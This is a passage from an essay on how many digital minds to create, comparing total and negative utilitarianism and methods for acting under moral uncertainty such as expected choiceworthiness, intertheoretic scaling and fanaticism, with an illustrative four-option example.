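# How many digital minds to create: moral uncertainty and bargaining between total and negative utilitarianism

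## Total and negative utilitarianism on how many digital minds to create

Utilitarians judge actions by the well-being that results, but they disagree about how to add it up. Under total utilitarianism (the total view), the best outcome has the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, so adding a happy life makes the world better. Under negative utilitarianism (the negative view), only reducing suffering counts, so adding a happy life has no value of its own. Followers of both would treat the sick and stop torture, but they disagree about creating new lives. That disagreement has stayed mostly within population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about who and how many should exist, because humans have few ways of choosing how many people there will be or how happy they will feel. Digital minds could change that, because if computers can host minds that feel pleasure and pain, whoever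 controls the computers could create none, a few, or trillions of them and would have a large say in what their lives are like.

### What a digital mind would be, and why numbers matter

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and has experiences or interests that matter morally. It could be a simulation of a human brain or an AI system trained by machine learning. Nobody has shown that one exists. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, calls them currently "largely hypothetical", since present AI systems do not obviously qualify on most mainstream theories. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in early 2025, defining a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 50% chance that they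 will arrive by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who already found the idea plausible or important, so the figures are better read as the opinion of people who study the subject than as a scientific consensus.

If digital minds arrive, there may soon be many of them. Shiller forecasts that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. He counts systems that show traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and flexible intelligence, and leaves open whether they feel anything. Counting them is difficult, because one model on one cluster of chips might play a hundred different virtual friends. But neither total nor negative utilitarianism requires a count, because what matters on both views is how much happiness and suffering there is. The question of how many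 minds to create is therefore largely about how much computing power, energy and material to devote to them.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that digital minds could get an enormous amount of welfare from each unit of resources. They call a being that is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources" a "super-beneficiary", and describe several ways a digital mind could become one.

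- **Copying.** Software copies quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, so a population that would take humans centuries to reach could appear within a fraction of a lifetime.
- **Cost of living.** A digital mind needs no housing, food or medicine. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy which keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That would be 120 times as much life for the same energy.
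- **Speed.** Computer hardware switches millions of times faster than neurons fire, and a digital mind might think thousands of times faster than a human. If so, thousands of years of experienced life could fit into one calendar year.
- **Mood.** Evolution gave animals pleasure and pain as motives, and it was sparing with the pleasure. A few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, while no single meal can win it nearly as much, which may be why the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures. A designer could ignore that history and build minds whose joys are as intense as human agonies, without boredom or tolerance to wear them down.

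Large numbers of ordinary digital minds are a much safer assumption than a few minds with enormous capacity for welfare. Caviola and Saad asked survey respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and then to estimate what share of digital welfare ten years later would come from minds with more than a thousand times a human's welfare capacity. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was zero. Some respondents doubted that such minds could be engineered, others doubted that welfare rises in proportion to computing power, and a few thought that "a thousand times human welfare" might not mean anything. But copying and low living costs could produce a large population without any such minds. The respondents' median estimate was that, within five years of the first digital mind, all digital minds together would have the welfare capacity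 of a billion humans.

Over the long run, the physical limit on the number of digital minds is very high. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* estimates that 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth could support about 140 trillion digital lives at a time, if each used as much power as a human brain. (This figure uses the 12 watts per mind in his footnote; the 20 watts in his main text would give about 86 trillion.) *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) uses his estimates for the whole future of civilisation, which are about 10<sup>36</sup> lives for a biological civilisation spread across the Milky Way and about 10<sup>45</sup>, a billion times as many, for a digital one.

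### The case for filling the future with happy minds

For a total utilitarian, the case for creating many digital minds rests on these numbers. A happy life is good for the person living it, and a second equally happy life adds just as much value, regardless of whether that person already exists or what their brain is made of. Leaving empty a galaxy that could hold 10<sup>45</sup> good lives would therefore be a greater loss than any in history. Shulman and Bostrom write that those who value creating good new lives would consider a failure to create super-beneficiaries an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of the value the future could have had.

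One objection to total utilitarianism's case for creating more minds is that morality concerns only people who exist or will exist anyway. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a strict version of this view would leave the present generation with no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future ones, since almost any climate policy also changes which people are born. This is a strong reply to that view, but it doesn't apply to negative utilitarians, who care about the suffering of future people as much as suffering today and deny only that future people's happiness is a reason to create them.

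Many people are troubled by who bears the losses under the total view. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose, so that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Super-beneficiaries would be real utility monsters. Once they exist, Shulman and Bostrom observe, a simple utilitarian who could count on everyone's compliance would have to give them all resources and let humanity die out, unless humans were still useful. The total view also permits any amount of agony in some minds if the bliss in others is large enough. A total utilitarian can answer that a far larger gain to many is still worth a loss to a few, as in ordinary public policy. But the losers in public policy usually share in some of the gains, and here they would get nothing.

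### The case for leaving them uncreated

Negative utilitarians start with those who would suffer. The philosophers Knutsson and Vinding, who defend what they call suffering-focused views, argue that someone in unbearable pain has a complaint, while a happy being that was never created does not exist to have one. Knutsson and Vinding also don't see the absence of happy minds as a gap that needs filling, and they describe empty space as "unproblematic, flawless, and peaceful".

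A thought experiment in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) comes very close to the choice about digital minds. You control a supercomputer that can produce conscious states, and you may spend 10% of its power on moments of pain, like walking barefoot over hot sand, and 90% on moments of pleasure, like swimming in the sea, with no memory linking them. A person who crosses hot sand for a swim accepts the pain for her own later pleasure. On the supercomputer no one has made that trade, because the minds in pain never get the pleasure, so it is much less obvious that the combination is worth running. In another of the Center's examples, a traveller must choose between making 1,000 miserable beings happy on one planet and creating 1,000,000 happy beings on another, and many people would choose to help the miserable beings.

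These cases show that most of us don't simply add up pleasure and subtract pain across separate minds, but they don't show that new happiness is worth nothing. Someone who flies to the miserable planet may believe only that relieving misery comes first, and might happily visit the other planet afterwards. The Center's argument about minds with easy wishes is more direct. If well-being is the satisfaction of preferences, one could produce it in bulk by making minds whose only wish is already true (Shulman and Bostrom's example is a wish that at least fourteen stars exist). The Center may see this as pointless, and the philosopher Christoph Fehige, whom it quotes, concluded more generally that we are obliged to satisfy the preferences of those who have them, but not to create beings whose preferences are satisfied.

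In a very large population, even a tiny share of miserable lives can be a huge number. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, supposes a future population of 10<sup>32</sup> people, of whom 99.999999% are extremely happy. The other 10<sup>24</sup>, more than a hundred trillion times the present population of the Earth, have lives full of extreme suffering. A total utilitarian would focus on how large the happy share is, while a negative utilitarian would focus on how many people suffer.

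The standard objection to negative utilitarianism starts from a tiny amount of suffering. Knutsson and Vinding quote the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who said that if we could create either billions of ecstatically happy people, one of whom has a brief toothache, or nothing, a negative utilitarian would have to choose nothing. Hurka called this absurd. Critics add that a negative utilitarian would have to approve of killing every sentient being painlessly. Knutsson and Vinding answer that this second objection applies at least as strongly to total utilitarians, who would have to approve of killing everybody, even painfully, if happier beings took their place. This is fair, and Shulman and Bostrom's point about letting humanity die out supports it. On the toothache, they answer that nobody can create worlds to order, and that any real attempt to create a vast happy population would carry serious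 risks and use up resources that could prevent suffering. That may be so, but it defends only a practical policy. A negative utilitarian would still have to choose nothing in the imagined case, and anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to look for a milder form of the view.

### Strict, lexical and weaker forms of the negative view

Strict negative utilitarians count only suffering, so the toothache objection applies to them directly. Lexical negative utilitarians grant that happiness is good but use it only to choose between outcomes with equal suffering, so they too would prevent the toothache.

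A lexical threshold form avoids this. *Negative utilitarianism*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as the position that some amount of suffering is too great for any happiness to outweigh, while happiness can outweigh smaller amounts. On this view the toothache is acceptable but torture isn't. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) gives an argument for a position of this kind, with two main premises besides some structural ones. The first is that some population of terrible lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. The second is that adding happy lives to the world, however many, makes things worse overall if enough slightly bad lives are added along with them. So for any happy population, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh it. The terrible lives are worse than that number of slightly bad ones, so they would outweigh it too. No amount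 of happiness can therefore make up for the terrible lives. Mogensen doesn't simply accept this conclusion, but considers what one would have to believe to escape it.

The usual objection to thresholds is that pain varies gradually, with no natural point at which to draw the line. *against negative utilitarianism*, a post on the same forum, gives the example of someone scalded in boiling water. If the temperature is lowered a little at a time, the agony gradually becomes a slight inconvenience, yet somewhere along the way it must change from pain that no happiness can outweigh to pain that enough happiness can. Knutsson has replied, in a passage the post quotes, that a defender could let each further bit of happiness count for less and less. If the total value of happiness then levels off below some ceiling, enough suffering will exceed it, without needing a sharp line between one degree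 of pain and the next.

Weak negative utilitarians count happiness as good and use no threshold, but they weigh suffering more heavily, say ten or a thousand times as much as an equal amount of happiness. How much they disagree with total utilitarians about creating digital minds depends on that weight and on how much suffering there would be.

### Where the views part

If engineers could guarantee that digital minds would be happy, never suffer and have no bad effects on anyone else, a strict negative utilitarian would be indifferent between creating a trillion of them and creating none. She would have no reason to stop a total utilitarian from creating them, and a lexical negative utilitarian would favour doing so. Any conflict with total utilitarians over creating digital minds must therefore come from possible suffering in those minds or bad effects on others.

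A very large population would probably contain some unhappy minds, and some of the unhappiness might be built into how digital minds are produced. Several of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought that training could be a concentrated source of suffering even if life after deployment went well. Shulman and Bostrom foresee that economic pressure may favour frequently deleting outdated minds and replacing them with newer ones, which would mean huge numbers of short lives and early deaths.

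Another source is the risk that things go much worse than intended. Every feature that would let digital minds produce happiness efficiently could also let them produce misery. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin point out that a digital mind might experience many lifetimes in a few hours, and name suffering as an obvious concern. When Caviola and Saad asked whether the net welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative ten years after the first one, the median answer was mildly positive, but 20% expected it to be negative. The pessimists mentioned neglect, exploitation and the lack of legal protection. Vinding, drawing on the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the author Phil Torres, adds that a civilisation spread across space might be permanently at war.

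Creating happy minds also uses resources that could have prevented suffering elsewhere, which for a negative utilitarian counts against creating them even if they are perfectly content. But if digital minds helped to relieve suffering, a strict negative utilitarian would want them made for that purpose. Some philosophers hold that we need not fill the future with happiness but must make sure that it is positive on balance. As Shulman and Bostrom note, they might want many happy minds to offset the suffering of others.

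### A running example with four options

The options and figures below are illustrative and serve to compare methods for settling the disagreement. They are not forecasts, and they do not come from the literature. One unit is the happiness that would result if all available resources went into happy digital minds.

| Option | What happens | Happiness | Suffering | Total view | Negative view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
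| Full creation | All resources go into happy minds, whose suffering amounts to 1% of their happiness | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| No creation | Nobody creates any digital minds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safeguarded creation | 5% of resources go into safeguards that make suffering a hundred times rarer, and the rest into happy minds | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.9499 | −0.0001 |
| Mass misery | The minds suffer as much as they could have enjoyed | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

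The total view's figure is happiness minus suffering. The negative view's figure is simply minus the suffering, following the strict form. (The suffering under safeguarded creation is 0.95 × 0.0001, or 0.000095, which the table rounds.)

Both views reject mass misery. A total utilitarian ranks full creation first, safeguarded creation a close second and no creation far behind. A negative utilitarian ranks no creation first, then safeguarded creation, then full creation. Moving from full to safeguarded creation lowers value on the total view by 0.0401, or about 4%, and removes 99% of the suffering to which the negative view objects. A total utilitarian who gave no weight to the negative view would still not choose these safeguards, which use 5% of resources. They reduce suffering by only about 0.0099, so he would devote at most about 1% of resources to them. Justifying 5% requires concern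 for the negative view or more weight on suffering.

On the table's figures, a weak negative utilitarian prefers safeguarded to full creation once she counts suffering a little over 5 times as heavily as happiness. She would prefer creating no minds to full creation only if her weight were above 100, and to safeguarded creation only if it were above 10,000. In this example, most weak negative utilitarians therefore want the minds created with safeguards. The sharp conflict is with strict and lexical negative utilitarians, and with holders of a threshold view if any of the remaining suffering is bad enough to pass their threshold.

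An important assumption here is that a unit of suffering counts the same on both views, so that −0.01 in one column means as much as −0.01 in the other. This is an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how the size of a difference in value on one moral view compares with a difference on another, and a negative utilitarian might well dispute it. If she thinks suffering matters a thousand times more than total utilitarians suppose, all her figures should be a thousand times larger. Her ranking of the options would stay the same, but any method that adds the columns together would give different totals.

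The other assumption is that value is linear in resources, so doubling the computing power doubles the happiness, and the added happiness is worth as much as the original. Many human interests don't work like this, which is why Shulman and Bostrom can suggest that giving 0.01% of resources to humans and the rest to super-beneficiaries might satisfy nearly everyone. The example also leaves out existing humans and animals, and treats unused resources as doing no good. If those resources could prevent suffering elsewhere, creating no minds would score above zero on both views.

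### Being unsure which view is right

Many people who think hard about these arguments cannot dismiss either side, a state philosophers call moral uncertainty. It differs from uncertainty about the facts, since someone could know exactly how much happiness and suffering each option would produce and still not know which column of the table to use.

A person's credence in a moral view is the probability she gives to that view being right, and her credences in all the views she takes seriously add up to one. An option's choiceworthiness on a view is a number that represents how strongly the view favours it. In the example, the choiceworthiness of full creation is 0.99 on the total view and −0.01 on the negative view.

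The obvious policy, acting on whichever view seems likelier, can produce extreme choices that reverse after a small change in credence. Someone with 51% credence in the total view and 49% in the negative view would choose full creation, which saves 4% of the value on the total view but causes a hundred times more suffering than necessary. If her credence in the total view fell by two points, she would create nothing. Most people would find safeguarded creation more sensible in both cases, but the rule that would justify it is hard to state. Shulman and Bostrom remark that, depending on how one handles uncertainty about population ethics, the most choiceworthy course might be to spend everything on super-beneficiaries even while thinking this is probably not the best use of resources, or to set some aside for existing humans even while thinking that spending everything on super-beneficiaries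 probably is. They find the second result more plausible. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which argues for a focus on suffering, also recommends staying uncertain between plausible moral theories and taking cooperation into account.

The same arithmetic applies if, instead of one undecided person, two groups, one of total and one of negative utilitarians, each sure of its own view, must share control of the resources. Their shares of control replace the credences, and the table stays the same. Shulman and Bostrom offer their own compromise on several grounds, including protection against moral error, respect for moral pluralism, and the game theory of parties who would otherwise fight. But the two situations differ in ways that affect what a method should do. An undecided person wants to find the right answer and has no motive to deceive herself about her credences, while a group may bluff,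 threaten or walk away. Credences are also supposed to depend on the arguments, while control depends on wealth and power. Shulman and Bostrom warn that weighting people's preferences by their bargaining position comes close to "might makes right". The digital minds, whose happiness and suffering are recorded in the table, would have no bargaining position when the choice is made.

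## Weighing the views by probability and by what is at stake

Anyone deciding whether to insure a house considers how likely a fire is and how much it would cost. Many philosophers think that people who are unsure about morality should decide similarly, by multiplying an option's choiceworthiness on each moral view by their credence in that view, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest sum. This rule is called maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend it as their default and depart from it only where an expected value is not well defined.

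### Why stakes should count as well as probabilities

The main argument for the rule is a comparison with ordinary risk. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, point out that nobody should accept a coin toss that wins £10 on heads and loses £1,000 on tails. Cyclists also lock their bikes even when the chance of theft on a given day is under 5%, because turning a key is much less trouble than replacing a bike. Moral choices can be similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes someone with 49% credence that animals of a certain species matter morally, who could give a human a very slight benefit by doing those animals massive harm. It would be reckless of her to go ahead just because the harm probably doesn't matter. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*,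 adds that we use the same decision theory for the weather as for elections, so using a different one for moral uncertainty would need a special justification.

The simplest alternative is to follow whichever view one finds most likely. Greaves and Ord object that a person who divides her credence among many views may have only 10% in the most likely one, and following it could mean choosing an option that she is 90% sure is much worse than another. The result also depends on how she counts the views. Suppose she has 40% credence in the total view and 20% in each of the strict, lexical and threshold forms of negative utilitarianism. She would follow negative utilitarianism if she counted its three forms as one theory, with a combined 60%, but the total view if she counted them separately.

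She could instead choose the option most likely to be the best one. But if she is torn between the total view and the strict negative view, neither of these rules can select safeguarded creation in the running example, because neither view ranks it first. A case by Frank Jackson, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why that is a defect. A doctor has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and she can't tell which is which. The doctor knows that A isn't the best drug, but she still ought to prescribe it. If a perfect cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, A has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have an expected value of zero.

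Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, reject weighing moral views by probability and stakes. They hold that what we ought to do depends on which morality is true, not on our doubts about it. Harman argues that if those doubts mattered, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing. Her argument may be right about blame, but it doesn't help people who have to decide about digital minds before anyone knows which morality is true.

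### The running example on a common scale

Let *p* be a person's credence in the total view, and suppose that she gives the rest, 1 − *p*, to the strict negative view. On the scale of the example's table, both views count suffering equally and only the total view counts happiness. The expected choiceworthiness of an option is therefore

*p* × happiness − suffering.

This comes to *p* − 0.01 for full creation, 0.95*p* − 0.0001 for safeguarded creation, and zero for no creation. Mass misery scores −1 whatever her credences. If she can choose only between full creation and no creation, she should create the minds once her credence in the total view passes 1%. If safeguarded creation is also available, she should create nothing when that credence is below about 0.01%, choose safeguarded creation between 0.01% and about 20%, and choose full creation above 20%.

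Dividing the formula by *p* gives happiness minus 1/*p* times suffering, which is how a weak negative utilitarian values outcomes. Someone with 50% credence in the total view therefore acts as if suffering counted twice as much as happiness, and someone with 1% credence acts as if it counted a hundred times as much. A weak negative utilitarian wants the safeguards only if she counts suffering at least a little over five times as heavily as happiness, so the switch from safeguards to full creation comes at about 20% credence.

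Under this rule, a person who is 75% sure of the negative view would still create digital minds without the safeguards, even though these would use only 5% of the resources and remove 99% of the suffering. Safeguarded creation is worse than full creation by 0.0401 on the total view and better by 0.0099 on the negative view, so she would choose the safeguards only if she thought the negative view about four times as likely as the total view. Defenders of the rule can say that this is what sensitivity to stakes means. But the rule gives very little influence to a view that she thinks three times as likely as its rival.

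### Why large numbers favour the total view over many of its rivals

Greaves and Ord argue that the total view's advantage over several rivals grows with the population. The rivals include the average view, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, and variable-value views, which give each extra person less weight as the population grows. They also include person-affecting views, which, in the forms Greaves and Ord consider, count only people who already exist or who will exist whatever we choose.

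The first case adds one person whose life is good but below the average. Suppose average well-being is 50 and hers would be 10. Adding her to a group of nine lowers the average by 4, but adding her to a group of 999 lowers it by only 0.04. On the total view, she adds 10 in both cases. With a large enough population, even a small credence in the total view therefore outweighs the average view's objection.

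In two further cases, present people must decide whether to accept a small risk of extinction for a gain to themselves, and whether to make a sacrifice so that later generations can settle other planets. A person-affecting theorist cares about the gain or loss to present people, which is limited. On the total view, future people count too, so the stakes grow with the number of people who could exist.

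Greaves and Ord also compare the stakes in two cases, assuming that both views value a benefit to a living person equally. In their extinction case, they expect humanity to last another million years with seven billion people per century, and the present generation can lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being. The total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it, so about 1% credence in the total view is enough to justify it. In the settlement case, present people give up 10% of their quality of life for a century, and humanity gains 100,000 planets for 200,000 years, each with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The ratio in this case is 100 million to one.

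The view that prevails need not be the total view. On a critical-level view, a new life makes the world better only if its well-being is above some fixed level, and the total view is the special case in which that level is zero. Credences in several such views combine into credence in a single critical-level view. Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with critical level α should act as if she had 50% credence in a critical level of α/5. For digital minds, this matters most if their lives would be only slightly good. Creating minds below the combined level would count as a loss, and each additional mind would increase it.

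### Negative utilitarianism grows with the numbers too

Greaves and Ord do not discuss negative utilitarianism, so applying their argument to it is an inference. They say a view must count a larger population as worse, by an amount that increases without limit, if it is to avoid being outweighed by the total view as the population grows. They doubt that any plausible view meets this condition. Apart from critical-level views, their only example of a view that meets it is a "Reverse Total View", which assigns each outcome the negative of its value on the total view. They call this view completely implausible.

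Strict negative utilitarianism meets the condition as long as some fixed share of the new minds' experience is suffering. Ten similar galaxies of digital minds would contain ten times as much agony as one. More generally, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) argue in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that on almost all views that value a world by adding up a contribution from each life, the importance of adding people becomes astronomically large as their number grows, and it may be positive or negative.

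In the example, multiplying the happiness and suffering under full creation by any number *N* makes the expected choiceworthiness *N* × (*p* − 0.01). Against a strict negative utilitarian, the total view therefore still wins when *p* is above 1% and loses when it is below, however large *N* is. Larger numbers do help the total view against an opponent who ignores digital minds and objects only because creating them would make living people worse off by 0.01. The expected choiceworthiness is then *pN* − 0.01, and the credence above which creation wins falls from 1% to 0.001% as *N* rises from one to a thousand.

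Population size could still affect the dispute indirectly, by changing how much suffering there is for each unit of happiness. Good safeguards might become cheaper per mind in a large population, so that happiness grows faster than suffering, which would favour the total view. But a civilisation spread over many stars might be harder to police, which would favour the negative view. As the population in the example grows, a weak negative utilitarian approves of full creation more strongly if she weighs suffering less than a hundred times as heavily as happiness, and objects more strongly if she weighs it more than that.

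When large numbers favour the total view, they do so whatever exchange rate is set between the units of the different views, because a fixed rate cannot offset stakes that grow without limit under only one view. Between the total and the negative view, the stakes grow under both, so the exchange rate can decide which view prevails however many minds are created.

### The choice of a common scale

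A negative utilitarian might object that the table gives suffering the same weight on both views, and multiply all her figures by 1,000. This would not change which option she prefers, but it would change the conclusion of anyone who averages the two views.

| How much the negative view's values count | Full creation beats no creation above | No creation is best below | Safeguarded creation is best between | Full creation is best above |
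|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original table | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% and 20% | 20% |
| 10 times as much | 9% | 0.1% | 0.1% and 71% | 71% |
| 1,000 times as much | 91% | 9.5% | 9.5% and 99.6% | 99.6% |

The percentages are credences in the total view. The difference between a 1% and a 91% threshold comes entirely from the choice of scale. That choice affects the case for safeguarded creation much less. For someone with equal credence in both views, safeguarded creation is the best option whenever the negative view's values in the original table are multiplied by between about 4 and 9,500.

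Greaves and Ord show the same difficulty with the average view. Four people at well-being 50 have a total of 200, and sixteen at 25 have a total of 400. With equal credence in the total and average views, the larger group wins if we use these numbers as they stand. But one could equally write the averages as 50 million and 25 million, and then the smaller group wins. Makins separates two problems. The first is that a theory's values have no fixed unit, much as temperature has none until someone picks Celsius or Fahrenheit, so one needs some way to match the units of two theories. The second is that some moral theories may measure different things altogether, in which case their units could not be matched.

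One proposed answer is to find a group of cases whose relative values both views agree on, and to set the views' units equal there. Greaves and Ord do this in their figures for extinction and settlement, where they assume that the total and person-affecting views agree about benefits to living people. Total and strict negative utilitarians most obviously agree about suffering, which supports the scale of the original table.

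This works less well for a weak negative utilitarian, say one who counts suffering a thousand times as heavily as happiness. She and a total utilitarian agree that two units of happiness are worth twice as much as one, and that two units of suffering are twice as bad as one. Their views can therefore be put on a common scale by matching either happiness or suffering, and the two scales give different results. If a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views, full creation scores 1 − 10 = −9 on hers, and someone undecided between the views should prefer it to no creation only if their credence in the total view is above about 90%. If a unit of suffering is equally bad on both, full creation scores 0.001 − 0.01 = −0.009 on hers, and the threshold falls to about 0.9%. With equal credence in each view and all the options available, the undecided person would choose safeguarded creation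 on the happiness scale and full creation on the suffering scale.

This depends on whether the weak negative utilitarian thinks that suffering matters more than total utilitarians suppose or that happiness matters less. Ordinary arguments for her view don't settle this, since they concern only how suffering and happiness compare. Strict negative utilitarianism is the limit of her view as the relative weight on suffering rises without bound. If she and the total utilitarian agree on how bad suffering is, the value of happiness shrinks to zero in that limit, which gives the original table, but if they agree on how good happiness is, suffering becomes infinitely bad. So the neat answer for the strict view also depends on which of the two values is held fixed.

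The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a universal scale, an idea held by MacAskill and colleagues among others, on which every moral theory measures choiceworthiness in the same units. On such a scale there would be many versions of the negative view that differ in urgency, and a person would need a credence in each. Critics ask whether two theories that rank every option alike are really rivals, and how anyone could get evidence for one over the other.

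Even with such credences, the result depends on which view's unit is held fixed. Suppose someone gives 90% credence to the original exchange rate and 10% to one that makes the negative view count 1,000 times as much. If she holds the total view's unit fixed, the negative view counts on average 100.9 times as much, and full creation beats no creation only if her credence in the total view is above 50%. If she holds the negative view's unit fixed, so that the total view counts a thousandth as much under the second rate, the threshold is 1.1%. She could use a universal scale to determine which calculation was right, but only if she knew where each view belonged on it.

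Subjectivists hold that no exchange rate between theories is uniquely correct, and that a rational person must settle on one but may choose among many. Sceptics conclude that there can be no exchange rate, so the rule cannot be applied. Others ignore what the theories are about and rescale their numbers to a similar spread, as in variance normalization. According to Greaves and Ord, the total view overpowers its rivals less easily under such methods, although it sometimes still does.

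### Fanaticism

Sensitivity to stakes also has the unwelcome consequence that a small probability of a large enough payoff can outweigh any certain good. Philosophers call decision theories that allow this fanatical. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's Mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to repay you with any amount of good you name. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if you name a large enough amount, the tiny chance that he isn't gives handing over the wallet the highest expected value.

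Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, shows that a very improbable moral view can determine a choice if the stakes on that view are high enough, as in Pascal's mugging. Suppose that on a moderate view, one option is worth 10 and another 5, while on a fanatical view, the first is worth 5 and the second a million. For someone with 99.999% credence in the moderate view and 0.001% in the fanatical one, the expected value is about 10 for the first option and 15 for the second. If she maximizes expected value, she has to choose the second option, even though she is almost certain that the view favoring it is false.

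Weighing views by probability and stakes can lead a person to follow a view she thinks is almost certainly false, whether that view favors creating digital minds or opposes it. If she is 99.999% sure of the strict negative view and gives the other 0.001% to a version of the total view with values a million times larger, she should choose full creation. If she is instead 99.999% sure of the total view and gives the remainder to a negative view with values ten billion times larger, she should create nothing.

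Lexical negative utilitarianism raises a harder problem. It holds that no happiness can outweigh suffering, and one natural way to express this is to treat suffering as infinitely bad. Any credence in the view, however small, then rules out safeguarded creation too. If she also has some credence in a view on which creating the minds is infinitely good, her sum is undefined. Baker makes these points about infinite stakes in general, with absolute bans on acts such as murder as one example. Knutsson suggests that the value of happiness might level off below a ceiling, which would keep the numbers finite, but they could still be very large.

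MacAskill and colleagues, whom Baker quotes, reply that fanaticism is a general problem of deciding under uncertainty, and that the best solution to it elsewhere will probably be the best solution here. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, give a strong argument that no painless solution exists. Suppose an option is certain to save one life. Most people would call it an improvement to cut the probability to 99% of what it was and multiply the number of lives by a billion. After about 1,150 such steps, the chance of saving anybody is below one in 100,000. If every step is an improvement and betterness is transitive (when A is better than B and B better than C, A is better than C), the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Avoiding fanaticism therefore requires giving up transitivity or holding that at some step no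 number of extra lives could make up for the slightly lower chance, a position they call timidity.

Timidity, which follows if the value of saving or creating lives has an upper limit, would be odd to accept in this dispute. A total utilitarian with an upper limit would have to say, at some population size, that another galaxy of happy minds is worth almost nothing. If there were also a limit on how bad an outcome could be, then near that limit another galaxy of tortured minds would be almost no worse, and people would have reason to take wild gambles. A negative utilitarian would surely find this worse than fanaticism. Ignoring very small probabilities also has problems, because any cut-off seems arbitrary and many small risks can add up to a large one.

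Fanaticism also has a direct argument in its favor. Suppose you can either give a benefit to one person picked at random from a group of *n*, or take a gamble with a 1/*n* chance of giving everyone in the group a slightly larger benefit. The gamble is better for each member, because it offers the same chance of a larger benefit. It seems strange to refuse it on their behalf, even though in a large enough group this means choosing a tiny chance of an enormous good over a certain benefit to one person.

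### Attempts to stop the swamping

Baker doubts that defenders of the rule can borrow a solution from decision theory, even if decision theory has a good one. A person might use a bounded measure of value for her own choices, but she cannot insist that every moral theory do so, because total utilitarianism is a serious theory and its values have no limit. She could apply a limit to each theory's values herself, but then large stakes of very different sizes count almost equally. In one of Baker's cases, an option is worth 100,000 on a theory with 49% credence, and its alternative is worth 10,000 on a theory with 51%. A limit of 100 makes both worth about 100, so the alternative wins narrowly, even though ten times as much is at stake on the first theory.

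A more modest response is to give very little credence to theories with exaggerated stakes, as Greaves and Ord recommend for "hysterical" versions of ordinary views. Baker objects that we have hardly any grounds for ruling these versions out, since a theory and its amplified version agree about every case and give the same explanations. But the response can leave them some credence, as long as credence falls faster than the stakes rise. A version with values a thousand times larger would then get much less than a thousandth of the credence. Nobody has shown how fast credence should fall.

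Greaves and Ord suggest asking whether a case is more like insurance or Pascal's Mugging. A minute credence that it is good to set cats on fire for fun should not determine anyone's choices. But they think the total and critical-level views deserve a credence of probably at least 1%, and that following these views in the cases of extinction and settlement overturns only mild contrary preferences. The point about credence carries over to digital minds, and 1% is the credence at which full creation overtakes no creation on the original scale. The point about mild preferences carries over less well, because a negative utilitarian's objection to an enormous amount of new suffering is not mild. Greaves and Ord are also less comfortable with extreme cases. Under the rule, any population of excellent lives is worse than some far larger population of lives barely above the critical level, and they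 concede that this may be a reason to modify the rule when tiny probabilities are combined with enormous stakes.

Makins calls this problem "swamping" and attributes it to the rule's taking values straight from the moral theories, whereas decision theory normally works with what the person herself wants. In his example, a lottery winner has 40% credence in a view on which giving the money to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving it to her family is worth 10. She has 60% credence in a view on which the charity is worth 40 and the family 60. The rule favors the charity by 424 to 40, although she thinks it is probably the worse choice. Makins would have her ask how much she would want each option if a given theory were true. Someone who imagines that an amplified total view is true doesn't have to want full creation a million times more. All the numbers then measure the strength of one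 person's desires, so there is also no need to match the units of different theories.

Makins accepts that a person whose imagined desires were extreme enough would still choose according to an unlikely theory, and he sees nothing wrong with that. His proposal is more persuasive for private choices, where it matters what the chooser cares about, than for a decision about trillions of minds. Under his proposal, if two people had the same credences, one could rightly choose full creation and the other none, only because one would be less moved by suffering even if she were convinced that nothing else mattered. The minds that might suffer would have good reason to want a rule that depended less on the chooser's temperament.

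## Giving each view an equal say by equalizing variance

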